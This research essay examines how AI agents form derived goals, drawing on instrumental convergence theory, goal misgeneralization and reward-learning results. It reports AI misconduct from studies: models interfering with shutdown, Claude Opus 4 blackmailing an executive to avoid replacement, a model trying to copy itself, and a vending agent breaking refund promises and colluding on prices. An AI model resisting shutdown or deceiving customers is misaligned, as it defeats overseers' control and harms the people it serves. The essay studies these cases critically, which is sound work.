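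MAKER also asks for each move several times, and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other answer. If each vote is correct with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the chance of accepting the right move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The table applies this formula to all 1,048,575 moves. It assumes that errors in different votes are independent.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of no errors if 99% of votes are correct | Chance of no errors if 99.9% of votes are correct |
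|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | Almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | Almost 100% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the system completed the puzzle perfectly. They had checked in advance that errors were mostly independent. In two runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. In the full run, though, one move took 18 rounds. To reduce shared errors, the system discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens (the pieces of words a model reads and writes), because the model was more often confused in them.

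Making one move per call also keeps the cost down, since it then grows only slightly faster than the total number of moves. If each call had to make many moves, the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call, because long answers would rarely match exactly.

The Tower of Hanoi run is impressive evidence about execution, but it has almost nothing to do with derived goals, because the strategy in the prompt makes the puzzle's chain of means and ends unnecessary. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disc one peg along and making the only legal move with another disc. A model call can follow this rule without forming a subgoal or working out why the move helps.

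Voting could not have fixed a bad strategy either, because every call to the model would have followed it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out instructions from working out how to solve a task, and they consider it an open problem to find good ways to divide a task automatically.

### Calls within calls

A system can also let the model divide the task itself and give the parts to further calls. Zhang and colleagues' *Recursive Language Models* (2025) applied this to documents too long for a model to read reliably at once. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes how the model explores the document through a program, reads fragments of it, starts new calls to answer smaller questions and then combines the answers. On OOLONG, a test of reasoning over long documents, the system still performed well at one million tokens, while models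 that read everything at once did much worse.

In principle, the calls can nest to any depth. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes them as a stack of frames. A call can either solve its problem or add a new frame to the stack for a smaller problem. The model is given only the top frame, and when it finishes that frame, the answer returns to the frame below.

The number of frames therefore measures nesting depth, not chain length.

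Hiding the other frames keeps the text short but can leave out the reason for a task. Suppose the top frame contains only the question of which courier courses start in May. The call then omits the fact that the client needs a job, so the model has no basis for mentioning that one firm trains its couriers for free. The system as a whole still contains the chain from the course to the job, but the call that handles the course doesn't.

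Zhang and colleagues tested only one level of calls below the first. In 2026, Daren Wang tried a second level with two open models. One level made the models more accurate on complex questions, but a second made them less accurate. The extra calls also raised the running time on a simple search task from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. One small study can't settle how deep recursion should go, but the result fits the earlier calculations about planning in outline, where extra levels help only if the divisions are good and the lower levels rarely fail.

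Developers of commercial agents have been cautious about depth too. In 2025, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could give tasks to helper instances, but those helpers couldn't start their own. In early 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had the same one-level limit by default, although users could raise it. Companies can change these limits at any time, so the limits are evidence of what developers considered practical, not of what the models could manage.

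### Derived goals that nobody requested

In most of these tests, people supplied either the plan or a task whose steps they had in mind. Other researchers have tested whether models choose means that nobody suggested. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues wrote tasks to test whether models given some other goal would try to avoid shutdown, copy themselves or acquire resources. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

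If the model pursued copying because a copy could keep earning money, copying was a derived goal one link from the money. But the result may also depend on how the researchers worded the task. Jakub Hoscilowicz used the same tests in 2026 with Qwen3-30B, an open model, and added a short text to each prompt. The model showed the tested behaviour in about 82% of cases when the text encouraged it and in about 3% when the text discouraged it.

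Because the difference is so large, we can learn little about the model from a single percentage in these tests. The difference doesn't prove that the model was only playing a role, because a planning agent would also respond to the prompt. In the same way, a courier who plans to cycle through a park will choose another route after learning that it is closed to bicycles.

A test by Palisade Research, a non-profit, led to a similar dispute. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2025) gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown, even when instructed to allow it. The highest rate of interference for any model and prompt was 97%, but rates varied greatly with the wording and position of the instruction.

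Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an early version of this test and argued that its instructions conflicted, because the models had to both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering with it.

This suggests that those models avoided the shutdown to finish the problems, rather than because they wanted to keep running for its own sake. In that case, avoiding shutdown was a derived goal of length 1, and it disappeared when finishing the problems mattered less. But the models may instead have had no goal beyond following whichever instruction seemed more important. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could keep the instructions the same and warn of a shutdown after the last problem, when staying on would no longer help.

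Another objection is that models recognise an artificial scenario and behave as a fictional AI would. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere placed models in an invented company, where each model learned that an executive planned to replace it. Some blackmailed him to try to prevent this. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

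If the model had been acting out a story, one might expect it to have blackmailed more often when it recognised the test. The comparison isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about a situation may not match what determines its behaviour, and because the researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that autonomous agents also took part in several serious hacking incidents in 2026. But an incident alone can't establish which goals were derived, because there is no comparison case in which the agent had a different aim.

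### Simulated businesses

A business simulation gives an agent more time to derive goals and more goals to choose from. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a vending machine. It starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash.

Money requires sales, sales require goods in the machine, and those goods require an order from a supplier, so the order is three links from the money. Each task is easy, but the agent has to keep doing them over a long period. Its instructions and tools reveal most of the chain, so success doesn't show that the agent worked it out alone.

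Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original experiment, averaging about $2,218 in cash and goods over five runs. A person who tried it once finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Backlund and Petersson found that agents could misread a delivery date or forget an order and then fail to recover. In one run, the model concluded that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

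These failures often began with a false belief about the business, such as that a delivery had arrived. So, as with the model that misread its grid, a poor result doesn't prove the agent has lost the chain. *AutoVend* (2026), a later test with many machines, makes a similar point about business simulations in general and scores several parts of the work separately.

Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a year, and a version called Arena makes several agents compete, each running one vending machine. Andon Labs, which made both, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 finished the year with about $8,017 on average, compared with $5,478 for the previous best model. The company also reported that Opus 4.6 promised customers refunds that it did not pay, and that in Arena it arranged with its competitors to keep prices high.

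The price agreement is a good candidate for a derived goal that nobody requested. The agent sought its competitors' cooperation so that it could charge more, and it charged more to increase its balance, which puts the cooperation two links from the final goal. But its instructions told it to do whatever it took to maximise that balance, and Andon Labs saw signs that it had identified its environment as a simulation. It may have treated the year as a game in which such agreements were allowed.

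Changing the instructions would show how much they influenced the agent's behaviour, but not what the agreement was for. To test that, researchers could pay the agent a fixed amount for each item sold, regardless of its price. High prices would then only reduce sales, so an agent that had wanted the agreement for profit should stop seeking one.

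## How a derived goal behaves while it serves the goal above it

An agent that plans well values a derived goal only as much as achieving it helps the parent goal. Suppose a courier can earn £100 today with a bicycle and £40 on foot. Getting a bicycle for the day is then worth £60. It is worth nothing if a friend lends the courier an equally fast scooter, or if the firm cancels the day's deliveries. An ideal agent therefore accepts substitutes for a derived goal and drops the goal when it no longer helps the parent goal.

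An agent also limits the resources it puts into one derived goal so that it has enough for the others. A person who has £200 and needs both a bicycle and training for a job shouldn't spend all the money on the bicycle. Someone who wanted a bicycle for its own sake might still spend it all.

An agent loses nothing by giving up a derived goal of this kind once the reason for it has gone. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent has a reason to protect its terminal goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He adds that this doesn't apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will routinely change as it learns more. Agents that rely on cached values are less flexible, and their derived goals can persist after the goals they served are gone.

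### Whether long chains make an agent less capable

An agent whose derived goals must respect every goal above them has more to consider than one that wants the means for their own sake. This matters for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could pursue any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a strong form, in which building such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal itself. Critics reply that agents that want resources for their own sake will always acquire them better than agents that want them for something else, such as making paperclips. If so, the most capable agents would all have resources as a terminal goal.

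In Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, imagines an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and derives a sequence of subgoals, W₁ to W_N. W₁ is to get control of matter, W₃ to build interstellar probes, W₁₀ to gather the materials for a probe, W₂₀ to lay rails for a cart of titanium, and W₂₅ to move a controller upwards. The agent must pursue each subgoal in a way that doesn't damage its ability to achieve the goals above it.

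Yudkowsky writes W₁′ for the goal of controlling matter whether or not the agent can make paperclips from it. W₁ includes only ways of controlling matter that lead to a high expected number of paperclips. Similarly, a person who wants money for food will look for paid work that leaves time to eat.

He argues that any competent agent already has to keep its subgoals from undoing one another, or it couldn't build a factory or even cross a room without tangling its limbs. An agent that wants matter for its own sake must therefore keep W₂ to W₂₅ from undoing one another, and wanting paperclips adds only one more goal at the top.

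If the agent checks each of the goals W₁ to W₂₅ against every goal above it, it makes 300 checks. Adding paperclips at the top requires 25 more, or about 8%. This is a rough estimate, and the real increase is probably smaller, because an agent can usually plan a railway without thinking about what the titanium is for. It would need to consider the higher goals only if its options included something drastic, such as building another superintelligence that wanted only to lay rails.

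Yudkowsky adds that an agent should accept a helper that uses, say, 5% more resources, because one that used fewer but hoarded resources and never gave them back would be useless to it.

If he is right, an agent that wants something only as a means can be nearly as good at getting it as one that wants it for its own sake. But he compares two agents that have to take the same steps, so his argument doesn't imply that a long chain is as easy as a short one. In the calculation above, doubling the number of goals would roughly quadruple the number of checks. Each extra link can also fail.

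*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an online essay, accepts that an agent can pursue resources without wanting them for their own sake, but argues that such agents may still lose to competitors. An agent with a narrow terminal goal has to keep that goal intact as its understanding of the world changes, while defending itself against rivals that don't have this burden. Yudkowsky's point about the 5% concerns an agent choosing its own helpers, and doesn't fully answer this. If the burden reduced an agent's growth factor by 5% each round, a rival without it would be about 169 times as large after 100 rounds.

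However, the essay doesn't measure the disadvantage, so it is hard to say whether competition would matter. It also concedes that an agent with a narrow goal might win early and then prevent further competition.

### The restaurant argument

The limits on derived goals may also affect how an agent treats others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, make the case with a cook and a chocolate cake:

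1. A cook whose only terminal goal is one cake doesn't care what happens to the kitchen afterwards. The oven can melt once the cake is done.
2. If the cook has no cocoa powder, getting some becomes a derived goal. The cook now has to get it without breaking the eggs or ruining the oven, because the cake needs those too.
3. In a restaurant, the cook's terminal goal is the restaurant's long-term success, and the cake is only a means to it. Nobody knows what customers will order tomorrow, so the cook has to look after ingredients and tools that many different dishes might need.
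4. Other cooks are working towards the same success. The cook should therefore be predictable, for example by putting the eggs back where the others will look for them.
5. Most tasks in the restaurant require clean plates, counter space and money. A cook who wants only the cake has a reason to seize them all, while one whose cake is a means has a reason to keep them available, and even to clear a counter for someone else.

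The first three steps follow from ordinary planning, since a good planner considers the damage one action does to the rest of the plan. But the restraint depends on having several needs of similar importance. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's essay points out that the cook is careful because no single subgoal is important enough to override the others. If the restaurant would close for good unless it served this one cake tonight, the cook would have a strong reason to take the other cooks' plates.

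Another reader gives the example of a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation. This may be best for the restaurant in the long run, but the other cooks can no longer do their present tasks. A shared parent goal therefore protects a derived goal only while the derived goal remains useful.

An agent can represent these limits by giving each shared resource a price in its plan. If an hour of oven time would bring in £20 when used for bread and £5 when used for cake, the cake has to wait or use another oven. Prices are more flexible than fixed prohibitions because they let a sufficiently important task use up something valuable. They work badly for harms that are hard to price, such as damage to the restaurant's reputation.

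### An agent without terminal goals

Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether an agent needs a terminal goal at all. A general-purpose mind must be able to handle derived goals anyway, so its highest goals could be of the same kind. Such an agent would avoid interfering with whatever most goals require, so it would leave most people free to pursue their own goals. They hope it would also be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down.

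The main objection is that the cook's restraint extends only to those who share the parent goal. The other cooks are worth helping because they contribute to the restaurant's success. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the cook might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. A rival restaurant shows the limit more clearly, since the cook may gain by buying the last eggs at the market before the rival can.

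Some argue that an agent could protect strangers by preserving what most goals require. If nearly everyone needs money and space, an agent that leaves these available will rarely obstruct anyone, whatever their goals are. But leaving something available for most goals doesn't guarantee that it's available to everyone. One reader notes that a cook's care for the kitchen doesn't make it a good home for cockroaches. The agent would still need some reason to count people among those whose needs matter.

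Opponents create a further problem because they give an agent good reason to hide its supplies and seize theirs, as an army does, whereas a cook has good reason to tell colleagues where the eggs are. If one agent becomes so powerful that nobody can help or hinder it, other people's goals may no longer limit it at all.

It is also unclear what the agent would do. Its goals can be drawn as points, with an arrow from each goal to the goal it serves. A terminal goal has no outgoing arrow. If the number of goals is finite and every goal has an outgoing arrow, following the arrows eventually leads back to a goal already visited. The agent might want money to get training and training to get money, and the diagram would contain no other reason for it to want either.

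*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) treats the proposal as a way of limiting an agent's impact, and raises the different problem that good advice and manipulation can both change what a person wants. A rule against interfering with people's goals therefore doesn't distinguish them. For example, telling a courier truthfully that the firm is about to close may change the courier's plans as much as a lie would.

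Bostrom's 2012 warning applies even to agents that do have terminal goals. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible may cooperate with people while this helps its calculations. Cooperation is then a derived goal, and the agent will drop it, as it would any other derived goal, if it expects to calculate more digits without people.

The restaurant argument is therefore a convincing account of how one agent's derived goals should limit one another. Extending it to an agent without terminal goals is a research proposal. Wentworth and Lorell suggest working out the limits mathematically and training AI systems to pursue shared goals alongside many copies of themselves, but they report no experiments.

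### Why different chains share links

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, intelligent agents with very different terminal goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. Money, for example, is useful to someone who wants food, a house or a trip to the sea. Safety and knowledge are also useful for many purposes.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that potentially harmful behaviour would arise from the nature of goal-driven systems, even if nobody programmed it in. He called these tendencies "drives", which would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading. Most people have a reason to file a tax return, because not filing would interfere with many of their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one.

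Bostrom identifies five kinds of shared means and notes limits to each.

| Shared means | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can keep working on its goal | An exact copy could do the work instead |
| Keeping its terminal goals | It will still pursue them later | Others will cooperate only if it changes them |
| Better thinking | It makes better decisions | It can get reliable advice more cheaply |
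| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Developing or learning to use it costs too much |
| More resources | It can carry out more projects | Rivals already control them, or it has no way to use them |

Even a modest goal could lead to a large demand for resources. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had counted them correctly. Each check would help less than the one before, but the agent would continue if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

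Critics object that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to seek it because he values his time more. Thorstad adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

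Thorstad also distinguishes pursuing a means at all from pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. Most people seek some money and influence, but very few try to take control of the world. An argument that AI systems will disempower humanity depends on the much stronger claim that they will pursue such means to a catastrophic degree.

### A theorem about keeping options open

The best-known attempt to prove part of the thesis is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In the simplified version that Thorstad presents, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always acts optimally. The power of a state s measures how well the agent can do from there:

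Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the value of the state if the agent acts optimally from then on, and R(s) is the reward it gets there now. E is the average over the rewards that the states might have, since nobody knows the agent's goal. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future rewards, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, for most ways of assigning rewards. One state has more options than another if its possible futures include a copy of all the other's possible futures, after relabelling the states. "Most" means that if one swaps the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the results favour the state with more options as favour the other. A second theorem shows that moving towards more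 options is likely, in a similar sense, to be the best choice, provided the agent can't reach the same states by another action.

Suppose a courier has to choose between two firms. The first offers one permanent route, the second offers a choice of two, and all three routes would start on the same day. The courier's favorite route is at the second firm in four of the six possible rankings of the three. If we know nothing about the courier's tastes, the second firm is therefore twice as likely as the first to have the favorite. If it offered nine routes, it would be nine times as likely.

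Turner and colleagues typically represent shutdown as one state that the agent can never leave. Almost any alternative offers more options, so an optimal agent avoids shutdown for most assignments of rewards. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one represents shutdown. If we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can't return, the same theorem implies that most agents would choose Dreamland over staying in the ordinary world. If a sensible agent would treat those states as much the same, counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour, and the original conclusion about shutdown is also in doubt.

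He also argues that we learn little about a particular agent by swapping rewards, because it acts on the rewards it has. Someone who loves the single route at the first firm will go there, no matter how many other tastes would favour the second. The theorem would support a prediction if designers or training picked goals roughly at random from these possibilities, but they probably don't. An agent trained to deliver parcels is more likely to care about parcels than about an arbitrary arrangement of states.

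### What follows if desires are random

Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are random. In a single choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would bring it more resources. This is because it might care about any difference between the actions, including the time it would spend getting the resources.

When there are three or more actions, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the probabilities of the agent choosing each of three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow finds that when the agent makes a series of choices, it is also biased towards keeping its present desires and towards actions that give it more choices later.

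He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. Having more choices later doesn't always mean having more resources. Someone who leaves a well-paid job with long hours might have less money but more choices.

His result therefore agrees with Turner and colleagues' on options but disagrees with Bostrom's wider list. It has the same weakness as a guide to real agents, because it assumes random desires. Gallow notes that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task. Many tasks people set require money, time or information, so shared means could be more common among trained agents than among agents with random desires.

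*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) argues that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. One account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, and another is that the action fits the goal. The paper concludes that neither account supports the dangerous form of convergence.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that a rational agent need not preserve its terminal goals. Its reasoning is that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This conflicts with Gallow's finding of a bias towards preserving desires. The disagreement matters less for derived goals, because all sides can accept that an agent will change them when they stop being useful.

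The case for shared links is strongest for ordinary goals in human societies, where money helps with many things. It is reasonably strong for keeping options open, and weaker for the claim that almost any intelligent agent will seek power or resources. The shutdown tests on language models described earlier do little to support that last claim, because their results depended so much on wording.

### Whether deeper chains share more links

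A longer chain has more links where a common means, such as money, could appear. If each link had an independent 20% chance of requiring money, a chain of three links would have a 49% chance of requiring it at least once, and a chain of ten links would have an 89% chance. In the earlier example of a person who wants food, money appears at both level 1 and level 4.

A goal far down a chain is often too specific to be shared with other chains. Yudkowsky's sequence begins with controlling matter, which would help with almost any large project, and ends with moving one controller upwards, which helps only someone operating that machine. Greater depth probably makes a chain more likely to contain at least one shared goal, without making each additional goal more likely to be shared. Nobody appears to have tested this by counting shared goals in real agents' chains.

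How long a goal lasts may matter more than how deep its chain is. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so gathering resources would only delay it. Bostrom's argument for survival, by contrast, starts with a goal that extends into the future. A person who wants dinner every night for thirty years has a reason to look after their health that a person who wants only tonight's dinner lacks.

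## How a means becomes an end

An agent can keep pursuing a derived goal after the goal it served is gone. A person who first wanted money to buy food may keep saving even when they have more than they could ever spend. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill argued that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and owes its worth to what it buys. But he thought people connect money so closely with those things that they come to want it for itself, sometimes intensely. He thought virtue could become part of a person's happiness in the same way.

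Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, called a motive functionally autonomous if it grew out of an earlier motive but no longer depends on it. One example is a former sailor's longing for the sea.

Misers are poor evidence that a means can become an end, because money serves many goals. Someone who never spends money may still want it for protection against poverty or for the respect it brings. An experiment can rule out such explanations by giving a means only one use and then removing that use.

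### Cues that outlast their reward

Rigoli describes an experiment of this kind by Parkinson and colleagues. They first showed rats a visual cue followed by sugar water. They then gave the rats sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Finally, they provided a lever that turned on the cue but delivered no sugar water, and the rats pressed it anyway.

A cached value would explain the result just as well as the cue having become rewarding in the way that food is. The difference would appear if the rats kept pressing. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no reward from the cue itself, a cached value of 1 would fall to 0.5 after the cue was shown once without sugar, and to about 0.06 after four times. If the cue had a reward of its own, it would keep its value however often the rats saw it.

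The rats chose an action in order to get the cue, so Rigoli argues that the cached value had entered their reward function, which sets how good each outcome is in itself. He considers the objection that a reward function by definition contains no cached values, but finds this definition too strict. As he uses the terms, a means can become an end even if the change later wears off.

Rescorla combined devaluation with second-order conditioning. A visual cue came before food, and a tone came before the visual cue. After the food lost its value, the animals stopped reacting to the visual cue but still reacted to the tone.

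| Signal | Links from food | Still reacted to it after the food lost its value? | Still worked for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue that came before food | 1 | No | Yes |
| Tone that came before the cue | 2 | Yes | Not tested |

Rigoli concludes that the cue was partly a means to food and partly an end, while the tone was only an end. More generally, he suggests that signals further from the original reward depend less on it. If this held for the running example, someone who lost all interest in food would lose some interest in money but might keep all their interest in training.

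Distance may not be the reason, however. The tone was further from the food than the cue was, but it had also never been part of a series that ended in food, so the animals had little opportunity to learn that it led to food. By contrast, someone who trains for a job to earn money for food goes through the whole series many times. Researchers could separate the two explanations by presenting the tone, the cue and the food in order from the start, and then spoiling the food.

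There is some evidence that the brain treats a cue's own value separately from its connection with food. Burke and colleagues studied rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. According to Rigoli, their results show that this region helps when an animal wants a cue as a means to food, but not when it wants the cue for its own sake. Researchers have not yet run similar tests on the other regions involved.

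Signals of harm can also acquire a value of their own. Rats avoid pressing a lever that turns on a cue they associate with electric shocks, and people in a gambling task avoided options that came with a cue for punishment. Animals also prefer options followed by a signal that no shock is coming. Savings may work like this safety signal, but nobody has established whether the animals want the signal itself or only the safety it predicts.

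### Gaps in the evidence about money

The empty cell in the table is the most important one for the idea that long chains produce new ends. An animal may react to a tone without wanting to hear it, and Rigoli notes that nobody has tested whether animals still work for a second-order cue after the food has lost its value. He adds that long training may make pressing for a cue resistant to devaluation, as it does ordinary lever pressing, but this is also untested.

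Money might be especially likely to become an end because it buys so many things. The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed that a stimulus becomes more valuable if it has accompanied several kinds of reward, such as food and water, than if it has accompanied only one. Experiments have supported this modestly at best. Rigoli proposed instead that the number of situations matters, so that money would be worth more to someone who shops in several markets than to someone who always uses the same one. He acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial.

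The lights and tones used in experiments are also much more concrete than goals like generosity or respect for tradition. Rigoli suggests that people might generalise from concrete cases, though he calls this explanation speculative. For example, someone who has gained approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents might come to value tradition itself.

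### Agents that hoard keys

Artificial agents can also keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents in mazes that contained keys and chests. An agent picked up any key it reached. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only action rewarded. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting.

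The researchers then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Half of the keys were now useless, but the agents usually went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, which only delayed the reward. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. The hoarding was consistent across ten training runs.

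Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent, as here, keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one rewarded in training. During training, "collect every key" and "collect as many keys as you can use" led to the same moves, so the agent could not learn from the rewards which rule to follow. The researchers suggest that the simpler rule may also have been easier to learn, because chances to collect keys came up more often than rewards did.

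The agents may have first valued keys as a means to the chests and then kept that value, like the rats with their cue. Or they may have learned to approach keys and chests as two separate habits, without ever wanting keys as a means. Only the first would be a means turning into an end, and the agents' behaviour at the end of training doesn't show which happened.

An agent's value estimates don't necessarily reveal its goal either. In CoinRun, another game that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the far right. Its critic, which estimates value, gave the highest value to standing at the wall there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it reached it. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while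 the actor, which chooses actions, had learned to go right.

Thorstad doubts that results like these tell us much about advanced systems, because many of them depend on very simple agents. He points out that any current language model could explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. But a model can make a mistake that it is able to explain. The language model that sometimes fetched a key even without a locked door might well have been able to explain that the key was useless. Thorstad is more convincing when he argues that no known case comes close to the degree of misgeneralization that would make an agent a catastrophic danger.

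### A reward for being on the way

In the keys-and-chests game, the reward was correct and the agents learned the wrong goal from it. Marklund and colleagues study what happens when the reward itself gives credit for a means. In their three-state example, the agent can choose to move or stay:

1. In the common state, the reward is 0. A move takes the agent to the middle state with a small probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains where it is.
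2. In the middle state, which is the means, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes or move on to the final state.
3. In the final state, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

The aim is the highest average reward per step. Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. An agent that always moves takes 102 steps on average to complete a round, about 100 of them in the common state. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 per round, or about 0.97 per step.

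Suppose that a designer gives the middle state a reward of 5 because it leads to the final state. An agent that stays there receives 5 per step, while one that keeps moving receives 105 per round, or about 1.03 per step. An agent that maximises this mistaken reward will therefore stay in the middle state forever. Its average true reward is then −1, the worst possible result.

| Reward given to the middle state | Average if the agent keeps moving | Average if it stays in the middle | Better choice by these rewards | True average that results |
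|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0.97 | −1 | Moving | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0 | Moving | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | Staying | −1 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 5 | Staying | −1 |

With r̂₁, r̂₂ and r̂₃ as the mistaken rewards of the common, middle and final states, the agent stays in the middle if r̂₂ is greater than r̂₁ and

r̂₂ > (r̂₁ + εr̂₃) / (1 + ε)

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.99, so a reward of 1 is enough to make the agent stay, even though the final state brings 100. It stays because moving on means a long wait before it can earn anything again. Similarly, paying someone for each day they spend on a training course gives them a reason never to finish it, especially if there is a long wait for a place on the next one.

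### The theorem and its conditions

The designer's mistake was to give the middle state a reward because of its value. Marklund and colleagues measure how far a mistaken reward r̂ does this with a number β, which they call the degree of conflation:

c r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV\*

Here r is the true reward, and V\* is the value of each state if the agent acts optimally, meaning the total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average. β is above 0 and at most 1, and when β is 1, the reward is simply the value. The formula includes the positive number c and the number k because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which policy is best.

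The theorem concerns rewards whose degree of conflation never falls below some fixed positive amount. However small that amount is, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that is optimal under the mistaken reward has a true average reward of −1.

The numerical example shows why a small error can matter. If the common state has a value of 0, the final state has a value of about 99 and the middle state about 97. The middle state's value is high because it is one certain step away from the large reward, but its true reward is only −1. Mixing in even a little of that value therefore raises its reward considerably, and a degree of conflation of just over 2% is enough to make the agent stay.

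In an earlier version with the full proof, Marklund and colleagues show that the theorem holds whenever ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For a conflation of 10%, that means ε below about 0.033 and M above 900. These limits are sufficient but not necessary, since the example with an M of 100 and a conflation of 2.1% meets neither and still goes wrong.

They identify two features of a task that make it vulnerable:

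- Some states have a high reward but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average.

The result also depends on how much the agent discounts future reward. Marklund and colleagues compare policies by their average reward over unlimited time, so an agent gains nothing by reaching the final state sooner. If the agent instead has a discount factor of 0.9 and the middle state has a mistaken reward of 5, staying is worth 50 and moving on is worth about 102, so the agent moves on. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth 500 and moving on about 203, so it stays. A longer planning horizon makes the result worse here, although it usually helps an agent that has an accurate model.

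The proof covers only this one example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be more widespread, but they leave a general theorem for later work. They also say their definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real tasks, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### How people's choices produce the error

Designers sometimes reward a means deliberately, because an agent learns faster with frequent rewards. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned rewards for hitting targets along the course learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap. In a 1998 study, an agent that earned rewards for steering a bicycle closer to a goal learned to circle the goal.

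The same error can arise even when nobody intends to reward a means. One common method learns a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. It assumes people prefer the clip with more reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose people also consider how promising the situation is when the clip ends.

Suppose both clips start with the same person at home. In one, the person enrols on a training course, and in the other, they turn on the television. A viewer prefers the first because the course leads to a job. Since the starting point is the same, the method can fit this preference only by assigning a higher reward to enrolling than to watching television, and so it records the value that enrolling gets from the job as a reward for enrolling itself.

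Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and one-step comparisons that connect all the states, the learned reward differs from the value only by a constant. In the three-state example, the agent then stays in the middle state whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). If ε is 0.01, this threshold is about 1.01, so the final reward doesn't have to be large. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value instead.

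The clearest real case of a means becoming an end is from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In a 2018 study, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent with a reward learned from people. To complete the level, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, which suggests people had approved of the climb because of what it led to. The task was vulnerable to this failure because the agent could reach the top of the ladder repeatedly but could complete the level only once.

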